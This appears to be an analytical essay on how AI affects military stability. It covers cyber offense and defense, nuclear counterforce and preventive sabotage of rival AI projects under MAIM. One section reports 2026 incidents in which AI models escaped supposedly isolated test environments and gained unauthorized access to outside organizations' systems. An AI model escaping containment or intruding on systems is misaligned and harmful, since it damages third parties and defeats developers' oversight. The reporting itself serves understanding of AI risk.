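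| AI makes installation ten times as fast too | Day 3 | Day 2 | Day 8 | 5 |

In the second row, both sides get the same help, but the target is worse off because most of its delay came from installing updates. If installation speeds up too, the exposure falls by nine-tenths. Whether AI favors attack or defense in cyberspace may depend more on how quickly a hospital or an air force can update its machines than on AI itself.

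Large organizations have reasons to be slow to change their software. A faulty update can shut down a power station, so operators test it first. Bengio and colleagues add that there is no standard way to check the quality of AI security tools, which makes them hard to adopt where reliability matters, while an attacker can use a tool that fails half the time. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that a language model can write a plausible but false report of a flaw in seconds, and an expert may then spend hours or days disproving it instead of fixing real flaws.

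### Which side do researchers expect to gain?

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments for an attacker's advantage in cyberspace and nine for a defender's, and asked how AI would affect each. An attacker needs only one success and can choose the target and the time. But a defender builds the network, can watch what happens inside it, and can put several barriers in the attacker's way. Lohn concludes that AI will strengthen some of these advantages, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged, so there is no single answer to which side it favors.

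The ratio that works for land war is also hard to apply to cyber operations. Lohn mentions estimates of the cost of an offensive cyber operation that differ by six orders of magnitude, the difference between a thousand dollars and a billion. With Y that uncertain, nobody can calculate Y/X. Cyberattacks also rarely take territory. They have played a smaller part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine than many people expected, although Russia had strong reasons to use its cyber capabilities.

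*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that attackers will gain more from AI than defenders. Attackers don't need an expert-level AI to do damage, and they can get around an AI company's safeguards by running a downloadable model on their own computers. Defensive research mostly looks for flaws without predicting which ones an attacker will use. The paper proposes that defenders build attacking agents and run them against their own systems.

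The RAND team is more hopeful about the long run. At present, an attacker has to find only one flaw among millions of lines of code, while the defender has to protect all of them. If AI helps programmers write code with far fewer flaws before it is released, there will be less to attack and less to patch. The team also warns that AI security systems are themselves targets, and that an intruder who takes over the program guarding a network also gains control of the network.

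These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different times and different software. As AI improves, attackers can exploit more flaws in old programs that nobody updates. New programs could be much safer, but governments and companies take decades to replace their old software.

### Results from 2026

AI has clearly become better at finding software flaws. AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of findings by Bengio and colleagues, reports that AI agents can identify 77 percent of real software vulnerabilities in controlled settings. The evidence on actual attacks was weaker when they wrote in February. Criminals and government-linked groups were using AI, mostly to do familiar things faster or on a larger scale. Theft of data and credentials had increased, but AI probably contributed less than other causes, and better detection may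 explain part of any recorded rise in attacks.

Bengio and colleagues also found that AI couldn't reliably carry out a long attack without human help. According to TechInformed, they described agents that ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done, or couldn't recover from a simple mistake. By July this judgment needed revision. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack*, reported that researchers had found AI in use at each stage of an intrusion. That doesn't mean one system carried out a whole attack alone, but companies testing their own models soon disclosed cases that came close.

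On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had reached the internet during tests of their hacking ability and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured. They were running without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models. Anthropic later engaged METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. In August, the UK AI Security Institute separately reported that one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, took unauthorized actions online in a test that deliberately gave it internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*,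 2026).

TechSpot reports that the first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In most runs the models had no way to reach a real target, so this isn't a success rate. The incidents show that AI can break into working systems without a person directing each step, and that its operators may not notice at the time. But they don't show how often AI would succeed against a military network whose defenders expected an attack, or whether defenders with equally good AI would have stopped these break-ins.

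Defenders could gain more from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program is free of certain flaws. Ordinary testing tries only some inputs and may miss the one that breaks the program, while a formal proof covers every input within its stated limits. A small, trusted program checks each step of the proof. Writing these proofs by hand is very slow, so few programs have them. If AI can write them much faster, defenders could protect far more software.

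In the model of software flaws, a proof moves the defender straight to the safe end of the curve for one kind of flaw in one piece of code. An attacker has no flaws of that kind left to find. This advantage is more durable than finding flaws quickly because it doesn't depend on who has the better AI.

However, a proof that rules out one kind of flaw does not protect against stolen passwords or mistakes in how a system is connected, like those that let Claude reach the internet in the summer incidents. It also protects only people who install the proven version. Because installation is slow, attackers will probably gain more from AI than defenders over the next few years, at least against old and poorly maintained systems. States could eventually reverse this by replacing the software in such systems with proven code.

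### How an uncertain balance affects states' fears

A general who doesn't know whether the balance is 3 or 1.1 will probably prepare for 1.1. In the earlier arms race example, that raises the forces each state needs from 15 to 110. Uncertainty alone can therefore cause most of the spending that a real shift toward attack would. Governments can also rely less on last year's estimate when the technology changes faster.

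AI also makes it harder to tell forces meant for attack from forces meant for defense. The same drones can be used to stop an invasion or support one. On land, this puts states in Jervis's second world, where defense has the advantage but offensive and defensive forces look alike. Cyberspace may be closer to his "doubly dangerous" first world, where the forces also look alike but offense has the advantage. If defenders have to build attacking agents to protect their own networks, as *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks* recommends, a rival that discovers those agents can't tell whether they are meant for attack or defense.

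Cyber weapons give states another reason to attack early. A state that has secretly found a flaw in a rival's air defenses can use it only until the rival finds and fixes it. As defenders' AI improves, they will fix such flaws sooner, so in a crisis the state may be tempted to attack while the flaw still works. Fearon argues that cyber weapons can also discourage war. If each side suspects that the other has penetrated its systems, neither can be confident that a complicated operation will go as planned, and starting a war looks riskier. He calls this a mild force for peace if the two sides are about equal. A state that could clear every intruder from its own systems and disable its rival's would have much more reason to attack.

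Leaders' beliefs may matter more than any of this. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Kreps and colleagues collection, argues that stability depends less on how fast AI advances than on what decision-makers expect from it. Weisiger thinks the pursuit of military AI will be destabilizing only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about its immediate effects. This offers limited comfort, because Van Evera found that elites usually overrate attack. Today's governments have only one large drone war to learn from, and people flew most of the drones.

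## Could AI make a disarming nuclear strike possible?

A state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons is hard to conquer or coerce, even if it is far weaker in other ways. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025 that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength. Yet they have had little success in making its government do anything it strongly objects to. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a richer rival.

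This limits what a country could gain by developing very advanced AI first. Better drones and a booming economy might help it seize a disputed island, but it still couldn't safely send its army toward a nuclear-armed rival's capital. If AI also let it destroy the rival's nuclear weapons, or stop them from reaching their targets, that limit would disappear. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the first situation "subnuclear dominance" and the second a "strategic monopoly". The paper suggests that superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might produce a strategic monopoly by revealing where submarines and mobile launchers are, or by making missile defense good enough to stop retaliation. It presents these as possibilities and doesn't estimate how likely they are.

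### Finding the weapons

Governments protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and having many of them. Keir Lieber, who doubted that railroads or tanks had much affected the risk of war, thinks computers are weakening nuclear deterrence. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo. Lieber and Daryl Press put the chance at about 90 percent in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), a summary of their argument published by the Belfer Center.

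If each warhead has an independent 90 percent chance of destroying its target, firing one at each of 200 silos leaves about 20 intact, and firing two at each leaves about two. Planners used to stop at two because the first explosions could wreck any warheads that followed. Press says in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023) that better accuracy has greatly reduced this problem. Firing three warheads at each silo gives an 82 percent chance of destroying them all. Even without AI, then, silos alone are no longer safe from a state with enough warheads, unless their owner launches its missiles before the attacking warheads land.

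Extra warheads are much less useful if the attacker doesn't know where to aim. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks. Suppose that one warhead wrecks any truck within 3 kilometers, and that half an hour passes between the last sighting and the explosion. A truck moving at 30 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within 15 kilometers, an area 25 times as large as one warhead covers, so the attacker would need about 25 warheads to destroy it. If AI sorts satellite images fast enough to cut the delay to 12 minutes, the truck can travel only 6 kilometers, and about four warheads are enough. For 100 trucks, the attacker would need 400 warheads instead of 2,500.

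AI is well suited to this job. Winter-Levy says the United States probably collects more satellite and radio data than its analysts can analyze. But the country that owns the trucks has cheap countermeasures. In the example, doubling the trucks' speed raises the number of warheads needed to destroy each one from four to 16. Crews can also hang nets over roads, build decoys, and move at night or under cloud.

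Submarines are harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mainly on sound. Modern missile submarines are so quiet that submarines have collided underwater. AI might detect a submarine's faint traces by combining sonar with magnetic readings and satellite images of the sea surface, and underwater drones could then follow it.

Forecasts disagree about whether new technology will make missile submarines easier to find. ANU's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent* (2020) looked 30 years ahead and judged that missile submarines would probably lose their advantages. Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, acoustics and AI, and found that only using AI to process passive sonar (listening without sending out a pulse) helped, with gradual gains. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in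 the coming decades. Sanchez's forecast is the better guide for now because it is more recent and identifies which technology helps and by how much.

The Cold War gives some reason for caution, however, because during parts of it the US Navy trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Press points out that the Soviets often didn't know how exposed they were. A submarine force can go from a country's safest weapon to its most vulnerable without its owner noticing. He also warns against judging each sensor separately, because the Americans combined sensors at chokepoints with years of watching where Soviet crews went.

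### Blocking the order to retaliate

An attacker could also target the systems that carry the order to fire. The American system has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars and flying command posts. Hackers using AI might blind some of them or delay the order. Fearon notes that this would disarm the victim only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before communications came back.

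He thinks the answer is to disconnect nuclear systems from outside networks much more strictly and protect the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Isolation can fail through carelessness, as it did when AI models escaped from supposedly isolated tests in 2026. But an attacker can't try out its malware on the real network, because the victim might mistake the trial for the start of a war.

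Retaliation may not need an order. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to launch a counterattack if its leaders were dead.

### Why 99 percent is not enough

Suppose an attacker must destroy 200 targets and has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, 200 × 0.01 = 2 targets survive. The chance that none survives is

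0.99^200 ≈ 13%

To have a 95 percent chance of destroying all 200 targets, the attacker must destroy each one with probability p, where p^200 = 0.95. So p is 99.974 percent, or about one miss in 3,900.

Real failures are not independent. For example, a new kind of decoy might fool the tracking software everywhere at once. In each row of the table, the attacker still destroys an average of 99 percent of the targets.

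| How failures are related | Chance that no target survives | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 13% | Usually one to four survive |
| One time in ten, a shared flaw cuts the chance per target from 99.9% to 90.9% | 74% | Usually one or two survive without the flaw, and about 18 with it |
| The attack works completely or fails completely | 99% | All 200 survive |

For a given average success rate, shared failures make an attack more likely to destroy every target, but they also make a failed attack much worse for the attacker. Better missiles can't remove the risk of a shared failure. If there is a 10 percent chance that the software is following decoys, the attacker's chance of complete success can't exceed 90 percent, even if every warhead lands exactly where it was aimed.

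The attacker also has to know these probabilities before it starts. To show with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than one target in 3,900, it would need about 11,700 independent trials without a failure. It can practice parts of the attack, as the US Navy did by following Soviet submarines, but it can't rehearse the whole attack. This is the most persuasive part of Fearon's case. He doesn't see how any AI could reliably estimate the odds of an untried operation with thousands of uncertain steps.

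### Adding doubt is cheap

Fearon also argues that the defender can make its weapons harder to find and destroy, often without advanced AI of its own. It can spread them among submarines, trucks, aircraft and buried stores, so that the attacker has to solve several different problems at once. Decoys give the attacker more objects to track. Crews can also choose their next hiding place at random, even by tossing a coin, so that no computer can predict where they will go, although a satellite may still see them move. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where hostile navies could not reach them.

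Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, doubts that software could find everything even with far better sensors. According to *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), one reason Geist gives in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* is that some data will be false, and deciding which reports to ignore takes knowledge that the reports don't contain. Geist told NPR that a bigger computer can't make up for missing knowledge (KBIA, 2023).

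The second reason is that the work of combining sensor reports grows faster than the data, a difficulty the RAND study of future warfare also raised. If each of 40 sightings could be a real launcher or a decoy, there are 2^40 possible combinations, or about a trillion. With 80 sightings, there are about a trillion trillion. A computer that checks every combination would have to be about a million times faster to handle 20 more sightings in the same time.

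Software rarely has to check every combination, though. Lin notes that Geist's result applies to the worst case and many real situations may be easier, and that an approximate answer may take far less computing than the best one. Both points help less with a disarming strike than on an ordinary battlefield, because an approximate answer may miss a submarine. The defender also influences how hard the problem is by choosing where to put its decoys. Geist thinks AI may help with deception at least as much as with detection.

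### Shooting down the survivors

Missile defense could improve these odds for the attacker, because it lets the attacker miss a few targets. Press argues that defenses which couldn't stop a full attack might "mop up" what remains after a first strike. In the earlier example, the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 targets, and we can assume that each target holds one missile with one warhead. A defense that stops 80 percent of missiles would let 40 through if all 200 were fired. After the first strike, however, each missile has only a 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2 percent chance of surviving and getting through. The defense therefore raises the chance that no missile arrives from 13 to 67 percent.

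The same defense offers far less protection against a surviving submarine. Winter-Levy says that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, and that if it fires 100, about 20 will get through.

AI could help a missile defense predict where missiles are going and tell warheads from decoys. But the software would need good data on a rival's decoys, and the rival can stage misleading tests. Decoys also tend to cost less than interceptors.

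In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that AI could reverse offense's cost advantage by doing most of the engineering and paperwork behind military hardware. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defender must outspend the attacker to keep up. If the interceptor costs only $100,000, the country with the AI lead can outbuild its rival. That would take a hundredfold cut in the interceptor's cost. Pimpale expects AI to make such hardware only about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, which would bring the interceptor down to the same cost as the missile.

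Even a tenfold cost cut looks ambitious on Pimpale's evidence. Research, development and administration made up roughly half to two-thirds of spending at two space companies, so eliminating them entirely would cut costs by a factor of two or three. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and parts. Pimpale expects those savings too, since much of the price of a specialized part covers design and testing.

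The United States is pursuing interceptors in orbit as part of Golden Dome, which President Trump announced in May 2025 at an estimated cost of $175 billion. The country's existing defense against long-range missiles relies mainly on 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Winter-Levy mentions that a system that might block North Korea's long-range missiles, but could not stop an arsenal the size of Russia's, could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

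Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of kilometers on its own. Fearon adds that a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities along drug-trafficking routes. These delivery methods would preserve deterrence, but hiding nuclear bombs in cities would make the world much more dangerous.

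### What if superintelligence finds something nobody has thought of?

Hendrycks and colleagues include "unknown unknowns" among the weapons that could upset the nuclear balance. Nobody can refute this, because nobody can list inventions that haven't been imagined yet. Fearon compares the argument to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI might do anything that physics allows, a government can't prepare for it or trust even its own leaders with that power.

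He prefers to ask what a superintelligence still couldn't do. It couldn't know the result of a coin toss in advance, or learn from a test that never took place. He concedes that he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run a nuclear force, though he suspects that nuclear deterrence might not then be among a country's five biggest problems.

Superintelligence would also have to turn its ideas into equipment. A rival would notice thousands of new satellites or large numbers of ocean sensors, and would have time to respond. Winter-Levy points to an important exception, software that gets much more out of data a country already collects. A rival might see no change. If AI improved in weeks and the rival needed years to adapt, the rival's forces could be exposed for a time without its knowledge.

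This is the most worrying version of the argument because it removes the countermeasures that Fearon relies on. But decoys, random movement and a mix of weapons also work against a surprise if they are already in place. Someone would also have to act on the software's answer. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report of where every Chinese nuclear weapon was. If the report was wrong about one submarine, the United States could lose several cities.

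A disarming strike on Russia or the United States therefore looks very unlikely unless AI advances much faster than those countries can respond. A country with a dozen launchers and few ways to hide them is in more danger. If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, it has an 89 percent chance of destroying all 12.

### Fear can do harm without a working first strike

Experts disagree about whether a partly successful strike would matter. Most academic theorists think that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal is nearly useless, because the other 10 percent would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long been to limit the damage from a nuclear war as far as possible, and by that standard losing two cities is far less bad than losing 20. If China's leaders think an American president might accept the loss of two cities, even a modest improvement in American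 sensors will alarm them.

A state that fears a disarming strike can build more weapons. If it wants 100 warheads to survive any attack and thinks its rival can destroy half of its arsenal, it needs 200. If it comes to believe that the rival can destroy 90 percent, it needs 1,000, whether or not the belief is true. The rival may take the extra 800 warheads for preparations to attack. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, notes that secrecy and the opacity of AI make it hard to signal what a military can do. By the same reasoning, a state that can't track its rival's submarines will struggle to prove that it can't.

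Changing launch procedures is faster and cheaper than building 800 warheads. A government can plan to fire as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, or let junior commanders launch if they lose contact with the capital. Both steps make retaliation more certain but also make accidental war more likely. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. He had only minutes to decide, and a missile fired from a nearby submarine on a low path might leave even less time.

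Horowitz (2026) expects states that are less confident in their second-strike forces to be more likely to use AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed. If so, the weakest nuclear powers may take the greatest risks with automation. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that such fears could make states quick to launch even if a first strike would never have worked.

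Treaties now do less to slow such a build-up. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The United States had already left the treaty limiting missile defenses in 2002. China, which is expanding its arsenal, was not a party to either.

Lieber and Press warn that a new treaty with deep cuts might make a disarming strike more likely to succeed. If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each target, cutting a force from 200 targets to 50 would raise the chance of destroying all of them from 13 to about 60 percent. During the Cold War, equal cuts also removed the weapons needed for the attack. Today an attacker could use accurate conventional missiles for part of the strike, and a treaty that counts only nuclear warheads would not limit those missiles. Limiting them would be much harder,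 because armed forces rely on the same missiles and sensors to fight conventional wars.

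## Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI program?

Advanced AI probably won't let one large nuclear power disarm another, but a government that isn't sure of this might attack a rival's AI program before the program produces anything dangerous. This would be a preventive attack, like Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor, but the leading AI programs are in the United States and China, which can both retaliate with nuclear weapons.

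### What makes an attack tempting

Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied this danger for RAND in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. By AGI they mean AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They ask how AGI would affect international stability if progress continued, and leave aside whether engineers can build it. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the final version of the paper. The table applies each one to AGI.

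| Variable | An attack is more tempting if leaders think that | It is less tempting if they think that |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and the first state to get it will stay ahead | AI will spread slowly through economies and armed forces, which leaves time to catch up |
| How well an attack would work | The rival's program depends on a few vulnerable sites | The rival has dispersed and hardened its data centers and has spare ones |
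| What an attack would cost | The fighting will stay limited | It will grow into a general war |
| Whether conflict is coming anyway | The rival will attack or make excessive demands once it is stronger | They can live with a stronger rival |

A simple sketch, which is not part of the RAND paper, shows how these variables work together. If the only alternative is to do nothing, an attack appeals to a state when

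s × q × L > C

Here s is the chance that the attack works, and q is the probability the state assigns to the rival gaining a decisive advantage and using it if there is no attack. L is the state's loss if the rival does so, and C is the loss the state expects from the attack itself. The table sets L at 100.

| Situation | s | q | s × q × L | C | Does an attack appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders doubt that AI will be decisive | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6 | 10 | No |
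| Leaders think it is as likely as not | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| The rival disperses its data centers | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | No |
| Leaders see a higher risk of nuclear war | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15 | 40 | No |
| Same risk of war, but leaders are certain that AI will be decisive | 0.3 | 1 | 30 | 40 | No |

Between the first two rows, the leaders become more convinced while both countries' technology stays the same. The attack starts to look worthwhile once q passes one in three. In the last row, the attack is too likely to end in disaster to be worthwhile, however convinced the leaders are.

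C also depends on leaders' beliefs. A C of 10 corresponds to a 1 percent chance of nuclear war if they consider nuclear war ten times as bad as domination by the rival, and to a 10 percent chance if they consider the two equally bad. Leaders who think the rival means to destroy their country may therefore accept far more nuclear risk than leaders who expect to lose only influence and trade.

The sketch also assumes that a successful attack stops the rival permanently. If the attack only delays the rival, and the delay prevents half the expected loss, q must exceed two in three instead of one in three.

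Burdette and Demelash compare three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. The retitled final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. Both versions find an attack more likely when a state wants to keep a monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent one. The sketch suggests two reasons. A state with AGI knows what the technology can do, so it has less doubt about what a rival could do with it than a state that has to rely on a forecast. Its own AI may also make an attack more effective and less damaging to the attacker.

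RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to act especially strong. But it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or near the danger is.

Games with human players give some evidence that beliefs about the AI race affect how aggressively states would act. In Intelligence Rising, a game developed by academics, players act as government leaders and company executives. *Seeing the future of AI* (Axios 2025) reports that governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Participants who thought the first state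 to get AGI would have an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Players face no real consequences for ordering a strike, so these games are weak evidence of how often real leaders would order one.

Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, points out that advisers who convince government leaders that AGI will transform the world may make them more willing to attack, but that hiding the possibility of such a transformation from them is hard to defend.

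### Threatening sabotage to keep the peace

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, put the RAND study at the low extreme of opinion about how likely preventive conflict is, and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a superpower won't accept being far behind in AI, because a rival that builds a vastly more capable AI can dominate everyone else if it controls the AI, and puts everyone in danger if it loses control. Other states therefore have a reason to interfere even if they trust the rival's intentions.

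Hendrycks and colleagues describe a standoff in which a state that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the standoff between nuclear powers that both have second-strike forces. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended such a project, a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that satellites would easily spot it and that China would not wait for it to succeed.

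An attacker would begin by spying. It could then use insiders to tamper with the training data or the model's weights (the numbers that store what an AI has learned), or hack the training process so that the finished AI performs badly. If covert sabotage failed, it could openly disrupt cooling systems or nearby power plants. Missile strikes on data centers would come next, though the paper considers them probably unnecessary. As a last resort, the attacker could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

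Ideally, no state would have to attack. A state that expects sabotage to make its project fail has little reason to start it, and governments wouldn't need to negotiate a treaty for this deterrence to work. The standoff would delay superintelligence, and a state that wanted to keep developing AI could accept inspections to avoid sabotage.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence has limits. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes MAIM as a system in which states respond to a bid for dominance with preventive sabotage. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, but a state practicing MAIM has to act earlier, based on a judgment about what a computing project will become.

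It is also harder to deter a project than to make attacking it worthwhile. Suppose that success is worth 100 to the state building the AI, and that sabotage would cost it 10 in time and equipment. If sabotage works with probability s, the state gives up only when

s × 10 ≥ (1 − s) × 100

So s has to be at least 91 percent, whereas 30 percent was enough to make an attack attractive in the earlier sketch. Between those two figures, one state builds and the other attacks, which is the outcome MAIM is supposed to prevent. Repeated sabotage would narrow the gap, since four independent attempts with a 30 percent chance each would stop the project 76 percent of the time. Raising the builder's potential loss to 100 would also lower the required s to 50 percent, but a threat that severe brings back the danger of a general war.

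Critics also doubt that states can agree on what would trigger sabotage. The same data center can train a better customer-service program or a system meant to design weapons, and when progress is steady there is no obvious moment to act. The MAIM proposal counts defining the thresholds among its hardest problems. It calls for states to spell out an escalation ladder, the order in which they would move from spying to stronger measures. A rival could learn from the ladder what kind of attack would come next, but not which training run would provoke the first one. To identify such runs, the proposal suggests inspections, perhaps by AI systems that examine a site and report only whether a destabilizing model is being created there. It calls these AI inspectors "speculative but increasingly plausible".

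The attacker also has to notice the project in time. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* judges that if AI takes months or years to become superintelligent, China would probably have time to notice and respond. A sudden breakthrough might catch China unprepared, although a breakthrough like that would be surprising given how steady AI progress has been.

Another objection is that an AI program, unlike the Iraqi and Syrian nuclear programs, may not depend on one vital building. A company can keep copies of a model in several places, and its researchers will remember how they built it. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly address a different defense, burying the data centers. They say this could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and that insiders and hackers could still do damage. This is a good argument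 about a single giant site, but it applies less well to many ordinary sites. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that AI development may one day need less computing power and fewer large centers, and hope that inspections would then help.

The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. To reduce that risk, the paper proposes relying on cyberattacks and building data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. It also argues that sabotage is useful partly because it is hard to detect, since training runs often go wrong unpredictably. But a government that can't tell sabotage from a software bug may miss the intended warning, or it may blame a rival for an ordinary failure and retaliate.

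Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, when it was already fighting the United States. These bombings therefore resemble the many wartime attacks on nuclear sites more than a peacetime attack to stop a rival's research.

### Protection, retaliation and reassurance

Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers how a state can avoid being attacked in this way. It can protect its AI facilities by hardening, hiding or duplicating them, so that an attack looks likely to fail. It can threaten to retaliate, so that an attack looks too harmful to the attacker. It can reassure its rival, for example by being open about its work or sharing technology. In the sketch, protection lowers s, the threat of retaliation raises C, and reassurance lowers q or L.

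These measures can work against each other. Suppose a rival is holding back because s and q are both 0.3, which gives an attack an expected gain of 9 against a loss of 10. The state then hides its main data center. The rival's chance of success, s, falls to 0.25, but the secrecy makes it more suspicious that the program is dangerous, and q rises to 0.5. The expected gain is now 12.5, so hiding the data center has made an attack more likely. Building spare data centers in the open would avoid this problem, though a rival might still wonder why a peaceful program needs so many.

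Threats of retaliation do little to stop an attacker that expects to remain anonymous. Everyone would know who had fired a missile at a data center, but a state may never find out who corrupted its training data or killed one of its scientists. A government that threatens a violent response to any interference will also find it harder to persuade others that it would use superintelligence gently.

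Protecting data centers also conflicts with MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the 1972 treaty kept the superpowers from building large missile defenses. Burdette and Demelash instead recommend dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centers so that AGI development doesn't depend on a few sites. Which policy is better depends on which danger is greater. Vulnerable data centers let other states stop a rival from gaining superintelligence alone, but they also invite an attack that could start a war.

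In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to protect itself by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter the military uses of a rival's AI, whichever country is ahead. Rideout is meant neither to win the AI race nor to slow it down. Resilience makes a rival's attack less likely to succeed. Countermeasures reduce what the United States would lose by falling behind, so its own leaders would have less reason to attack. This makes Rideout attractive even to someone who has no idea how fast AI will advance. The security dilemma still applies, because American cyber tools meant to shut down Chinese military AI in a war might look like preparation for a first strike.

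*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr, also favors resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance. He calls MAIM compelling but doesn't want great powers to enforce controls on AI by threatening to attack each other.

In the Kreps and colleagues collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether going slower would help. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage replies that speed leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal also conflicts with Powell's finding that a shift in power is most dangerous when it happens all at once. Her proposal would shorten the period of uncertainty but leave less time to bargain or adapt.

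### Promising not to use an advantage

Patell and Guest examine reassurance in the hardest case, in which the United States gets far ahead and its rivals fear for their survival. Under their strategy of restraint, the United States could still have powerful AI, but it would have to convince other countries that it wouldn't use that AI to "trample" them, or threaten their existence as states.

A promise reassures a rival only if an aggressive government would be unwilling to make it. Suppose an aggressive American government values exploiting a decisive advantage at 100, and the reputation it would lose by breaking a public promise at 20. It would make the promise, wait until it had the advantage, and then break it. The rival therefore can't use the promise to tell whether the government is aggressive. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, in which a penalty that looks large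 today may be trivial compared with what the United States could gain later.

A government's intentions can also change, which is called the type shift problem. A rival may believe that the current American government is peaceful but worry about the next one, or about how power might change the current one. Superintelligence would make this worry worse because it would give a government more power than any has had before.

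The most reliable answer would be a "foreclosure guarantee," Patell and Guest's term for an action that makes trampling very difficult or impossible even for a government that wants to do it. The technical versions they discuss are speculative. More practical measures include diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, and changing who inside the government can use the most powerful systems and how. A future president might reverse many of these measures, but reversing them would take time, which could give other countries warning.

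They are more hopeful when the rival has doubts. It may not be sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to trample others. Suppose it puts these chances at 70, 80 and 90 percent, each assuming that the one before holds. Then

q = 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.50

which is enough for an attack in the earlier sketch. If American reassurance lowers only the last figure to 55 percent, q falls to 0.31 and the attack no longer appeals. The rival still thinks that the United States would more likely than not abuse a decisive advantage, but reassurance has done enough to prevent a war. It may not have to last forever either, since the rival might expect to catch up.

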